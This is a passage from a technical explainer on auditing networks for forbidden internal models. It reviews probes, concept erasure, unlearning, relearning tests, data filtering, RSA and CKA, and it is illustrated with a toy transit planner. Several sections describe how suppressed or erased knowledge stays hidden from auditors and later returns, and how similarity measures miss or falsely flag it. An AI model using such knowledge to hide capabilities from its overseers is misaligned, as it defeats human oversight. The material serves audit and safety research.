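Fel and colleagues produced the same situation in DINOv2, a large image network. They trained it to tell land birds from water birds using 2,066 pictures in which every land bird appeared in front of land and every water bird in front of water, so a network could solve the task using only the background. When they tested the ordinary network on both kinds of bird against both backgrounds, it was right only 51.6% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background.

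They next trained the network with a penalty on *reliance*, meaning how much the answer changes when the activations move in the direction that represents the background. For a linear final step with weights *w* and a background direction *v*, all their measures of reliance are zero exactly when *w*·*v* = 0. The next step in Code 4 has weights (1, 0), and the direction for line A's delay is (0, 1), so *w*·*v* = 0 and the reliance is zero.

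With the penalties, accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%. With three of the penalties, the original linear probe for the background still had an AUROC near 1. So the network still contained easily readable information about the background but had largely stopped using it to identify birds. If the background had been a prohibited domain, a probe would have flagged this network just as strongly as the one that relied on the background. That would be a false alarm unless the ban also covers information that the network could easily start using again.

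If an auditor deletes the direction that a probe reads and the output stays the same, the network may still be using the variable through a neighbouring direction. This is because the direction that detects a variable best may not be the direction in which the activations move when the variable changes. In a version of the bird experiment that kept the image network fixed, penalising the difference between the average activations for the two backgrounds gave about 90% accuracy on the worst combination, while penalising a trained probe's direction gave about 80%.

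### What erasure leaves behind

A developer who finds a forbidden variable may try to remove it. *Linear concept erasure* changes a layer's activations so that no linear probe can predict the variable better than chance. A standard method called LEACE does this while changing the activations as little as possible.

Fel and colleagues applied LEACE to the background at the ninth layer of DINOv2 while the whole network continued training. At that layer, the original linear probe fell to an AUROC of 0.44, and a newly trained linear probe reached only 0.59. A non-linear probe still scored above 0.98. Within two layers, both linear probes worked again.

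Code 3 in the toy shows how this can happen. The two days on which riders switch have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average (½, ½). The other two days have (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the same average. LEACE makes averages match in this way, which leaves a linear probe no difference in averages to detect. But the information is now in how the two units vary together, because one is high and the other low on the days when riders switch, and they are equal on the other days. A layer whose units replace negative numbers with zero can turn Code 3 into Code 2, where a linear probe reads *p* perfectly. An auditor who uses only linear probes, and only on the layer that the developer edited, will pass the network.

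The experiments also showed a forbidden variable changing form under a penalty. When the penalty stayed fixed on the background's original direction, the network's representation of the background drifted away from that direction during training and escaped the penalty. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps kept up with the drift and raised accuracy on the worst combination from about 85% to 95%. The drift was milder in a language model with 7 billion weights trained with a penalty on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users too readily. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly trained linear probe still scored perfectly. An auditor should therefore at least retrain the probe every time the developers retrain the network.

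In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied suppression in a network small enough to trace each feature's contribution. The network compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and rebuilds all 16, so several features must share space. In the main experiment, features A and B lie in opposite directions along one axis, so any linear edit that removes B's direction also removes A. LEACE, one such edit, roughly doubled the network's error on A.

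They then trained the network to stop reporting B while continuing to report everything else. With the compressing half held fixed, the AUROC of the B output fell to 0.505, close to chance. Restoring only the constant that the B output unit adds to its sum brought the AUROC back to 0.815 on average across 100 networks, so B's signal was still in the network. Training had lowered that constant until the sum was nearly always negative, and the unit outputs zero for negative sums.

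The recovery was partial. At a threshold that raised false alarms on about 1% of inputs without B, the restored output caught 35.5% of the inputs with B. Another repair, which took the absolute value of the suppressed signal, also made the output larger, but its AUROC was 0.159 because it responded mainly to A. An auditor who looked only at inputs containing B would have counted this repair as a success, so the test also needs inputs without B.

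When the compressing half could also change, suppression looked much more like deletion. A linear probe's score on the compressed layer fell from 0.867 to 0.511, and restoring the constant had no effect. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. When Samanta and colleagues added random noise at 10% of the activations' typical size, that score fell to 0.502, so B had survived only in very fine differences between activations. B was still present by a strict definition, but a network that must tolerate any noise probably could not make much use of them.

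Training only the other 15 outputs weakened B's contribution just as much as suppressing B directly, because B was interfering with their predictions. When the researchers held B at zero in the inputs, so that it couldn't interfere, its contribution didn't shrink at all. They don't claim that large language models behave the same way. Restoring the constant also requires a copy of the network from before the suppression, which a developer would normally have but an outside auditor might not.

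### Retrained networks as a standard

So far, information has counted as "gone" when a particular probe fails to find it, but there is always a stronger probe that might find it. Research on unlearning has a better standard, which is to compare the network with another one trained from scratch without the data that the first was meant to forget. This second network is the opposite of a reference network, because the auditor knows that it never saw that data.

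Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, applied this standard to networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. They used seven unlearning methods to remove one class from a trained network, and they trained ten new networks on data without that class. Five of the methods looked successful when judged by accuracy, which fell to zero or almost zero on the forgotten class and stayed at about 97% or higher on the other nine.

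The results were different at the last hidden layer. On photographs of the forgotten class, another retrained network had an average CKA score of 0.800 against the ten retrained networks, while none of the unlearned networks scored above 0.630. Retrained networks differ among themselves, so Yong and colleagues resampled the ten networks 10,000 times to estimate the normal range. They counted an unlearned network as different only if it fell outside that range at least 95% of the time. On the forgotten class, all seven unlearned networks met this criterion, and the additional retrained network did not.

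The differences extended beyond the forgotten class. One method, SCRUB, moved the activations for forgotten photographs in nearly the same direction as retraining did, with a cosine of 0.93 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). For the other nine classes, the cosine was −0.28. An auditor who tests only inputs from the prohibited domain could miss such a difference.

The paper also proves a theorem that shows why outputs are a poor guide. An unlearned network can give exactly the same output as a retrained one on every example in the data and still have a different distribution of activations in its last hidden layer. Braun and colleagues measured this freedom in linear networks.

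If, as the theorem implies, harmless changes of form can make two networks with the same outputs look different, then a mismatch with the retrained networks doesn't prove that anything of the forgotten class remains. One of the seven methods had a CKA score of only 0.017 because it had damaged the network so badly that accuracy on the other nine classes fell to 28%. A match doesn't prove that the forgotten class is gone, either. Yong and colleagues say that a result inside the normal range means only that no difference was detected.

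### Relearning tests

A *relearning test* measures how quickly training brings the knowledge back. A few examples should be enough to restore knowledge that a network has only suppressed, while a network that never had it should need many more. Yong and colleagues trained each network on five photographs of the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) it needed to recognise at least 90% of new photographs of that class.

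| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not reached |

The results for SSD and POUR-D are good evidence that something of the forgotten class remained. Both recovered the class well before any retrained network did, and they kept more of their other abilities. SCRUB recovered it fastest, but it got every other photograph wrong, so it had presumably just started giving the same answer to everything. Amnesiac's results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a mismatch with a retrained network is evidence of hidden knowledge. Its last hidden layer was extremely unlike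 a retrained network's, with a CKA score of 0.087 on the forgotten class, yet it never recovered the class.

A network can also pass a relearning test because it is too damaged to relearn. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on 11 unlearned versions of a language model with 8 billion weights, using questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Two versions regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining. Some others regained little because their general behaviour had collapsed. An auditor should therefore check that the network can still learn and perform ordinary tasks before treating its failure to relearn the forbidden one as evidence of removal.

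False alarms arise when the retraining itself teaches the forbidden material. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that this may happen with TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark. TOFU's permitted and forgotten parts are so similar that training on the permitted part alone may teach a network about the forgotten part, even if the network has never seen it.

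At least two safeguards address this. One is to train the network further on some of the forgotten facts and ask only about the rest, which the further training could not have supplied if the facts are independent of one another. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes such tests on a language model, using 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts, in which much of the rest came back. The other safeguard is to put a retrained network through the same test and count only the difference. In *UNO* (2025), which tested image generators this way, every unlearned network trained on photographs of faces regained more of the forgotten attribute than the retrained one did. Results on other datasets differed sharply, so a good result in one domain may be a poor guide to results in another.

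Forgotten material can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes language models that recovered unlearned material after training on separate, harmless data. A network could therefore pass its audit and later regain the forbidden model during a routine update.

### Keeping the domain out of the training data

Because unlearning often leaves some of the forbidden knowledge in the network, several groups have tried to prevent the network from learning it at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from texts on hazardous biology, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered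 models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions about hazardous biology.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text from the removed domain, over ten times more than the best methods that developers apply after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text made no difference to them, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous material. One would expect this contrast if the filtered models lacked the knowledge and the others had only suppressed it.

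The models' knowledge was hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers gave 46% on the standard test, where random guessing gives 25%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also found that training the filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores. They suspect that this made the models just familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test. An auditor who relied on the raw score could therefore mistake skill at multiple-choice tests for evidence of a forbidden model.

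Filtering seems to become more effective as networks grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When they removed individual tokens, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents instead gave a factor of only about 30. On two medical examinations, the filtered models scored around chance.

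Later work has cast doubt on how to interpret slow relearning. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) note that a network's weights can be rewritten without changing the function it computes. Such a rewrite leaves the information in the network unchanged, but it can make further training change the network much faster or slower. They proved that a network can contain no information about a set of labels and still learn them in a single step. They also found that rewriting the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models could eliminate or even reverse the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models.

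There is also evidence that a network can be slow to learn a subject for reasons other than never having seen it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the main training data and also trained the network at intervals to get worse at predicting such text. At a billion weights, this network needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as a network trained with filtering alone. So among networks that all score badly on the forbidden subject, the slowest to relearn it may not be the one that contains the least knowledge of it.

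A relearning test is therefore more useful when the result is positive. If a network recovers facts that nobody has shown it again, and does so faster than a retrained network while keeping its other abilities, the facts were very probably still in the network. Slow recovery is weaker evidence that the facts are gone than it seemed in 2025, especially if the developer had a reason to make recovery slow.

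### Rebuilding the domain from permitted material

Filtering can fail because some forbidden text slips through. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases quoted in them. Filters strict enough to catch nearly everything also discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the text it targeted, but only 44% of what it removed was targeted text. The paper instead explores steering the unwanted knowledge into chosen weights during training, so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. Earlier versions of this idea still worked when half of the harmful examples had no label.

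Even if a filter removed all the forbidden material, a network might work it out from what remains. Language models can do this on a small scale. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities, and it could then identify the city as Paris, although no single distance was enough to do so. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the general finding that models can learn a hidden concept from examples that each reveal only part of it, and then apply the concept to new tasks. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) lists further cases, including models that can describe a behaviour after seeing only examples of it. The models in these experiments already knew a great deal about the world, including where Paris is. The experiments therefore show that a network can connect scattered clues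 to a concept it already has, which is easier than inventing one it lacks.

The most direct measurement comes from networks that model proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They used each network to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then correlated the rankings with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for networks trained with viral proteins and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for networks trained without them. The 36% estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%.

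Presumably some of what a network learns from other proteins holds for viral ones too, since the same chemistry governs both. The details fit this explanation. In the two largest sizes, filtering harmed predictions of viral protein stability less than predictions of how well the virus functions. Its effects also varied widely across virus families. In the largest network, the correlation fell by 0.34 for one family and hardly at all for two others. An average over the whole domain would hide this variation, so an auditor needs to test the parts of a prohibited domain separately. Training on the removed families restored nearly all the lost performance, for at most about $80 in computing time.

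Some knowledge is much harder to rebuild. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text that stops in that year. The developers measured how surprising descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 were to the model. Surprise began to rise around the cutoff and was higher for later events. One would hope for this result, since text from before 1913 does not determine the date of a later election. A filter is more likely to keep out facts like this than facts that can be derived from permitted ones, such as whether Yudkowsky's 333 is prime.

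A network may not need to rebuild the forbidden domain if its input supplies the information. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about hazardous biology when the input included the relevant summary of a research paper, so they could still reason with facts they had not learned. A forbidden model might likewise form only while the network is processing suitable documents, and a probe trained on ordinary inputs would then miss it. An auditor can test for this by including material from the forbidden domain in the inputs.

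Human psychology would be much harder to filter out than medicine or virology. Those subjects have vocabularies that a classifier can learn to recognise, and most documents don't mention them. But training on almost any text could produce the implicit human models that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

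## Representational similarity analysis

Training a probe requires labelled examples, which an auditor may not have. An auditor with a reference network can instead use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Because RSA involves no training, it can't learn to do the network's computation itself, as a probe might.

### Comparing distances

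RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brains with computer models but couldn't tell which unit in a model corresponded to which measurement in a brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, avoided this problem by comparing the distances between activation patterns instead of the patterns themselves.

An auditor runs both networks on the same inputs and saves the activations of one layer in each. For each network separately, they compute the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs and put the results in a table. They then correlate the two tables. If *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the two layers' activations for input *i*, and *d* is the chosen distance, the tables are

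*D*ᵢⱼ = *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) and *E*ᵢⱼ = *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ),

and the score is

RSA = Σ(*D*ᵢⱼ − *D̄*)(*E*ᵢⱼ − *Ē*) / √[Σ(*D*ᵢⱼ − *D̄*)² · Σ(*E*ᵢⱼ − *Ē*)²].

The sums cover every pair of inputs once, and *D̄* and *Ē* are the average distances. A score of 1 means the distances in the two tables rise and fall together in exact proportion, and −1 means the distances in one table fall in exact proportion as those in the other rise.

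RSA measures each distance within a single network, so the two layers can have different numbers of units and the two networks can have entirely different designs. This is RSA's main attraction for an auditor, who may have to compare a transit planner with a reference network someone else built for another purpose. With straight-line (Euclidean) distance, rotating a layer's cloud of points or enlarging it evenly doesn't change the score, but stretching it in one direction does.

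The auditor has to choose a distance measure and a type of correlation. Early studies mostly used 1 minus the correlation between two patterns as the distance. That doesn't work for the toy planner, because its layers have only one or two units. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes squared Euclidean distance as one of several measures that are now standard.

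### Scoring the four codes

Suppose the reference network uses Code 1, a single unit equal to *p*. The four kinds of day make six pairs, and the table gives the squared Euclidean distance for each pair.

| Pair of days | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delays / only A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| No delays / only B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No delays / both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Only A / only B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
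| Only A / both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B / both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 |

Code 2 scores 0 against Code 1, Code 3 scores −1, and Code 4 scores −0.49. An auditor who expected a forbidden model to score high would clear Codes 2 and 4, even though a linear probe can recover *p* perfectly from both.

Codes 1 and 2 agree on five of the six pairs. The exception is the two days with a single delay, which are identical in Code 1 but further apart than any other pair in Code 2. This disagreement exactly cancels the agreement about the day with no delays and the day with two. A table for *p* written by hand would give the same result, because it is identical to Code 1's.

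Code 4 scores badly because of the unit 10*a*, which the next layer doesn't use. Shrinking this unit to *a* raises the score from −0.49 to 0.5, and deleting it raises the score to 1. The timetable is the same in all three cases. Braun and colleagues saw similar instability in their drifting linear networks, where RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever the comparison included either of the two types of network whose hidden layer is almost arbitrary.

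A score of 0 isn't a natural dividing line either, because a layer that contains only *a* scores −0.5 on these four days even though it carries no information about *p*.

The other choices matter too. *Rank correlation* uses only the order of the distances, and *cosine similarity* doesn't subtract the averages.

| Distance and comparison | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean, ordinary correlation | 0 | −1 | −0.49 |
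| Plain Euclidean, ordinary correlation | 0.32 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Either distance, rank correlation | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Squared Euclidean, cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

An auditor using plain Euclidean distance might report weak evidence of a forbidden model in Code 2, while one using squared distances would report none. With cosine similarity, every code looks fairly similar to the reference, and the copy of the raw inputs scores higher than Code 4.

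*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) uses the cosine version and shows how irrelevant activity comes to dominate a distance table. Squared distances add up across units, so if a layer contains a signal plus unrelated noise of strength σ, its table is roughly the signal's table plus σ² times the noise's table. When the noise is strong and covers many units, all pairs of inputs are about equally far apart. The paper concludes that noise lowers the score, but this doesn't always follow for cosine similarity. A table whose distances are all equal scores 0.82 against Code 1, higher than any code in the table above.

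### False alarms from confounded inputs

Suppose an innocent planner has a unit that counts the late lines, and it uses this count to decide how many spare drivers to call in. If the auditor's sample has no days when both lines were late, the count equals *p* on every day in the sample, and the layer scores 1 against the reference. Adding that kind of day lowers the score to −0.38.

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls it a *mimic effect* when two systems compute different things but the inputs happen to make their distance tables match. The paper also describes a *modulation effect*, in which the score for the same two systems depends on which inputs the researcher samples. Codes 1 and 2 are an extreme case. They score 1 if the sample leaves out days when only line A is late, and −1 if it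 leaves out days when both lines are late.

To show that this can happen in large networks, Dujmović and colleagues trained an image network to sort photographs into ten classes. They then trained other networks on copies of the photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the class. These networks classified new images perfectly when the pixel was present and did little better than chance without it, so they had learned to find the pixel and learned almost nothing about the objects.

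The pixels for two classes were placed close together if the normal network represented those classes as similar. A search adjusted the ten positions until the distances between them had a correlation above 0.90 with the normal network's distances between classes. On images with the pixels, networks trained with these positions matched the normal network about as well as two normally trained networks match each other. The scores were much lower for networks trained with unrelated or reversed positions, and for all of the pixel networks on images without the pixels.

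The same trick worked with brain recordings. One experiment compared networks with activity in the part of macaques' brains that responds to objects, recorded for 3,200 images in eight categories. Networks that relied entirely on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels matched this activity as well as networks trained on natural images did.

Real data might not contain a confound tuned so carefully to its target, so in their last experiment Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels without consulting the target. They used an obvious hierarchy of six categories, with pixels for living things near one another and pixels for faces closer still. On 92 images, networks trained on these pixels matched human brain recordings as well as normally trained networks did, whereas networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture,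 could have the same effect. The experiments don't show that a confound of this kind produced any particular published result.

Material about human psychology probably has this sort of structure too. Angry messages resemble frustrated ones in vocabulary as well as in mood, and both differ from cheerful ones. A network that represents only words might therefore have much the same distance table as a network that models the writers' feelings.

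### How much the sample matters

It is usually hard to say how wrong an RSA result is, because nobody knows the correct distance table. Vowels are an exception, because phoneticians can place each one on a plane using the two lowest resonances of the speaker's vocal tract and measure distances there without using a neural network. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 ways of representing speech against these distances in fifteen languages.

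Trained speech and audio networks had a median score of 0.90. Simple descriptions of the sound's frequencies, which involve no learning, scored 0.85. Networks with random weights scored 0.50, and a network trained only on images scored 0.33. To interpret a score, an auditor therefore needs to know what an untrained network would get on the same inputs.

The advantage of trained networks over the simple descriptions depended heavily on which vowels were compared. In English, which has 28 vowel categories in this data, two random selections of five vowels would give advantages that differed by 0.146 on average, while the advantage itself was only 0.0545. Using more vowels did not change the average result, but it made the ranking of trained networks and simple descriptions more stable. The correlation between rankings from two random selections was only 0.31 with five vowels, compared with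 0.84 with fourteen.

Khaous and Wisniewski also looked for a quick way to recognise a bad sample. Researchers often discard very short recordings, which removes some vowels more than others. The correlation between how much this rule skewed a sample and how much damage it did was only 0.118. Checking whether a sample looks balanced is therefore a poor substitute for repeating the comparison on other samples.

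These results come from studies of vowels, and the largest effect comes from English alone, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other subjects. But the choice of inputs would matter at least as much for a prohibited domain, which has no agreed list of categories and no external standard for catching mistakes.

### Misses when the forbidden feature is quiet

The oversized unit in Code 4 is artificial, but ordinary training can also make a useful feature hard for RSA to detect. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1. The hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which extends the toy's *p* from two inputs to four.

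The networks learned to answer both questions perfectly on new lists. But according to Lampinen and colleagues' later account, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations of the last layer before the answers, while the hard feature explained only about 5%. The networks still used the hard feature. By moving the activations along the direction that represented it, the researchers could reverse the answer to the hard question without affecting the answer to the easy one.

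RSA gives more weight to features that explain more variance, which tend to be the easy ones, so it mostly compares those. When Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on different pairs of features, two networks that computed hard features could be less similar to each other than either was to a network that only copied inputs. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

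In another comparison, a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. An auditor could easily face the same situation when comparing a planner that does its permitted job and also models riders with a reference network trained only to predict riders. The planner corresponds to the network trained on both tasks, and the reference network corresponds to one trained only on the hard task, so RSA would group the planner with planners that don't model riders.

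The imbalance has at least two causes. One is that networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another is that a non-linear feature can have several internal codes that no linear map relates, as *p* does in the toy. A network may spread its computation over several of these codes, and another may use a different mixture. The gap disappeared when the researchers taught the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs as part of it.

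Rarity also reduces the variance a feature explains. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less than equally difficult features present in 50%. A complex model of a subject that rarely comes up in training would explain less variance for both reasons, and many forbidden models would probably fit that description.

An auditor cannot simply correct for the bias, because its direction varies. One family of image networks gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although shape was harder to learn. Some combinations of training methods also slightly favoured hard features.

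The bias can also cause false alarms. Neuroscientists often compare a model's RSA score with how well individual brains match one another. An auditor might likewise train several reference networks and flag any suspect that matches them as well as they match each other. But Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on several hard tasks matched one another less well than they matched a network trained on several easy tasks. The auditor's rule would flag the easy-task network, although it cannot do the hard tasks.

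These findings also weaken the hope that the most complex forbidden models would vary least from network to network. But they don't refute Yamins and Nayebi's theory, because its assumptions probably don't hold for a task as easy as an odd-or-even question about four inputs, and because RSA penalises stretching that the theory allows.

If the auditor has labels, they can avoid much of this problem by comparing only the part of each layer that bears on *p*. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) correlates the graded values from which two systems' decisions can be read. In a simulation, RSA levelled off because irrelevant similarity dominated the distances, but this measure kept responding to task-relevant similarity. In the toy, the values decoded linearly from Codes 1, 2 and 4 would match perfectly. But decoding those values requires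 a probe, so a match doesn't show that either network uses them.

### Choosing inputs that separate the explanations

The most direct defence against the mimic effect is to choose inputs for which the competing explanations predict different distances. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) describes a method that automates this choice. The method takes several candidate models that each predict a distance table, and adjusts the images until the predicted tables are as easy to tell apart as possible. The paper applies it to people's judgements of how different two faces look.

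For the transit planner, the candidates might be "computes *p*", "copies the delay reports" and "counts late lines". The method would favour samples that include days with two delays, because without those days, counting late lines and computing *p* give the same table. In the experiments with added pixels, photographs without the pixels also helped to tell the candidates apart.

The method can separate only explanations that somebody has thought of. A photograph contains millions of possible confounds, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that would remove them all when the experimenter doesn't know what they are. They recommend testing on more varied data and running experiments that change one suspected confound at a time. They also consider RSA more useful when one table comes from a clearly stated hypothesis than when both come from complex systems. This would favour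 a table the auditor writes by hand.

Better inputs don't prevent misses, however. The four kinds of day already separate the toy's three explanations, and Code 2 still scores 0.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Some confounding comes from the inputs themselves. If two photographs have similar pixels, the early layers of almost any network will give them similar activations, even if its weights are random. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) correct for this by computing a third distance table, *K*, from the raw inputs. They replace each network's table *D* with

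*D* − α*K*,

where α is the number that makes the remaining entries as small as possible, measured by the sum of their squares. They then calculate the rank correlation between the two corrected tables.

They tested whether this helps distinguish networks that should be alike from those that have nothing in common. They compared 50 networks trained on small photographs with a network trained on a larger collection. A pair counted as detected if its score was clearly above the usual range for pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by adding heavy noise to a trained network's weights or by shuffling the weights.

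| Part of the network | RSA: noise, shuffled | Corrected RSA: noise, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (earliest) | 18%, 88% | 100%, 100% |
| Block 2 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| Block 3 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 8% |
| Blocks 4–8 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Average over all eight blocks | 2%, 15% | 25%, 26% |

In another test, Cui and colleagues made copies of a network with increasing amounts of noise added to the weights. They then checked whether RSA reliably ranked the less noisy copies as closer to the original across 19 kinds of distorted image. The correction raised the success rate from 16% to 23%.

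The correction helps, but it deals only with confounds that show up in the distances between raw inputs. A single telltale pixel hardly changes the distance between two photographs, so the correction would probably barely reduce the mimic effect in Dujmović and colleagues' experiments.

In the toy, the correction is useful only for Code 3, which is a copy of the inputs. Subtracting the input distances leaves a table of zeros, so the auditor can see that the layer has added nothing. For the codes that contain *p*, the results again depend on the type of correlation. With ordinary correlation, Code 2 rises from 0 to 0.48 and Code 4 from −0.49 to 0.02. With the rank correlation that Cui and colleagues use, both codes score 0 before and after the correction.

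The correction also assumes that the inputs' distances have a simple additive effect on a layer's distances, which may be less true in deeper layers. That could explain why the deeper blocks show no improvement, although the two sets of photographs contain different kinds of object, so those blocks may really have little in common. Subtracting the previous layer's distances instead of the inputs' helped in deeper blocks, but it also discards whatever the earlier layers computed. A network builds up complex features over several layers, so an auditor looking for a detailed model of human psychology would mainly need the correction to work in the deeper layers, where it has helped least.

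## Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related to RSA and is more common in machine learning. Both methods check whether two layers arrange the same inputs in similar ways. They require a reference network but no labels or training, and the two layers can have different numbers of units.

### How the score works

The auditor collects the two layers' activations on the same *n* inputs, as for RSA, in tables *X* and *Y*, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. They centre every column by subtracting its average. Linear CKA is then

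CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of *Y*ᵀ*X* measures how strongly a unit in one network varies together with a unit in the other. The numerator adds up the squares of these entries over every pair of units, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

The same number comes from comparing inputs instead of units. The table *XX*ᵀ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which is a measure of how similar the network makes them. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ. An auditor can also replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. If *K* and *L* are the two tables of kernel values, the general form is

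CKA(*K*, *L*) = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √[HSIC(*K*, *K*) · HSIC(*L*, *L*)], with HSIC(*K*, *L*) = tr(*KHLH*) / (*n* − 1)².

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is an older statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. The matrix *H* subtracts the row and column averages, and tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. The usual alternative to the dot product is the RBF kernel, exp(−*d*²/2σ²), which shrinks towards 0 as the distance *d* between two inputs grows. The auditor chooses σ, which sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar.

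Linear CKA is a version of RSA. Subtracting the row and column averages from a table of squared Euclidean distances gives the table of dot products multiplied by −2. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two squared-distance tables centred in this way, whereas ordinary RSA subtracts a single overall average from each table. The two methods can give very different results. For example, Code 3 scores −1 against Code 1 under RSA but 0 under linear CKA, which is never negative.

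### Why it ignores rotation but not stretching

CKA stays the same if we rotate, reflect or evenly enlarge either layer's cloud of points. It generally changes under other invertible linear maps, such as stretching the cloud in one direction. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, chose CKA for comparing networks because it has these properties.

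A score should ignore rotation partly because the order of a layer's units is arbitrary, and reordering them is a kind of rotation (or reflection). But it shouldn't ignore every invertible linear map, even though the next layer can undo any of them. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score that did so generally couldn't distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs. An auditor with 300 days of delay reports and a layer of 4,000 units would get the same score for almost any network.

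They also argued that scale carries information. Networks learn fastest along the directions in which their activations vary most, and those trained from different random starts tend to have similar high-variance directions.

That argument concerns the usual results of ordinary training. An auditor is looking for any structure that performs the forbidden model's function, and a stretched version still performs it. For example, rewriting Code 2 as (*h*₁ + *h*₂, *h*₂) leaves every timetable unchanged but raises the layer's CKA with Code 1 from 0.45 to 0.87.

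### Scoring the four codes

Suppose again that the reference network uses Code 1 and the four kinds of day are equally common. After centring, *p* is (−½, ½, ½, −½) on the four days, so *X*ᵀ*X* is 1.

For Code 2, the centred units are (−¼, ¾, −¼, −¼) and (−¼, −¼, ¾, −¼). Each has a dot product of ½ with *p*, so the numerator is (½)² + (½)² = ½. The table *Y*ᵀ*Y* has ¾ on the diagonal and −¼ elsewhere, so its norm is √1.25, or about 1.118. The score is 0.5 / 1.118, or about 0.45.

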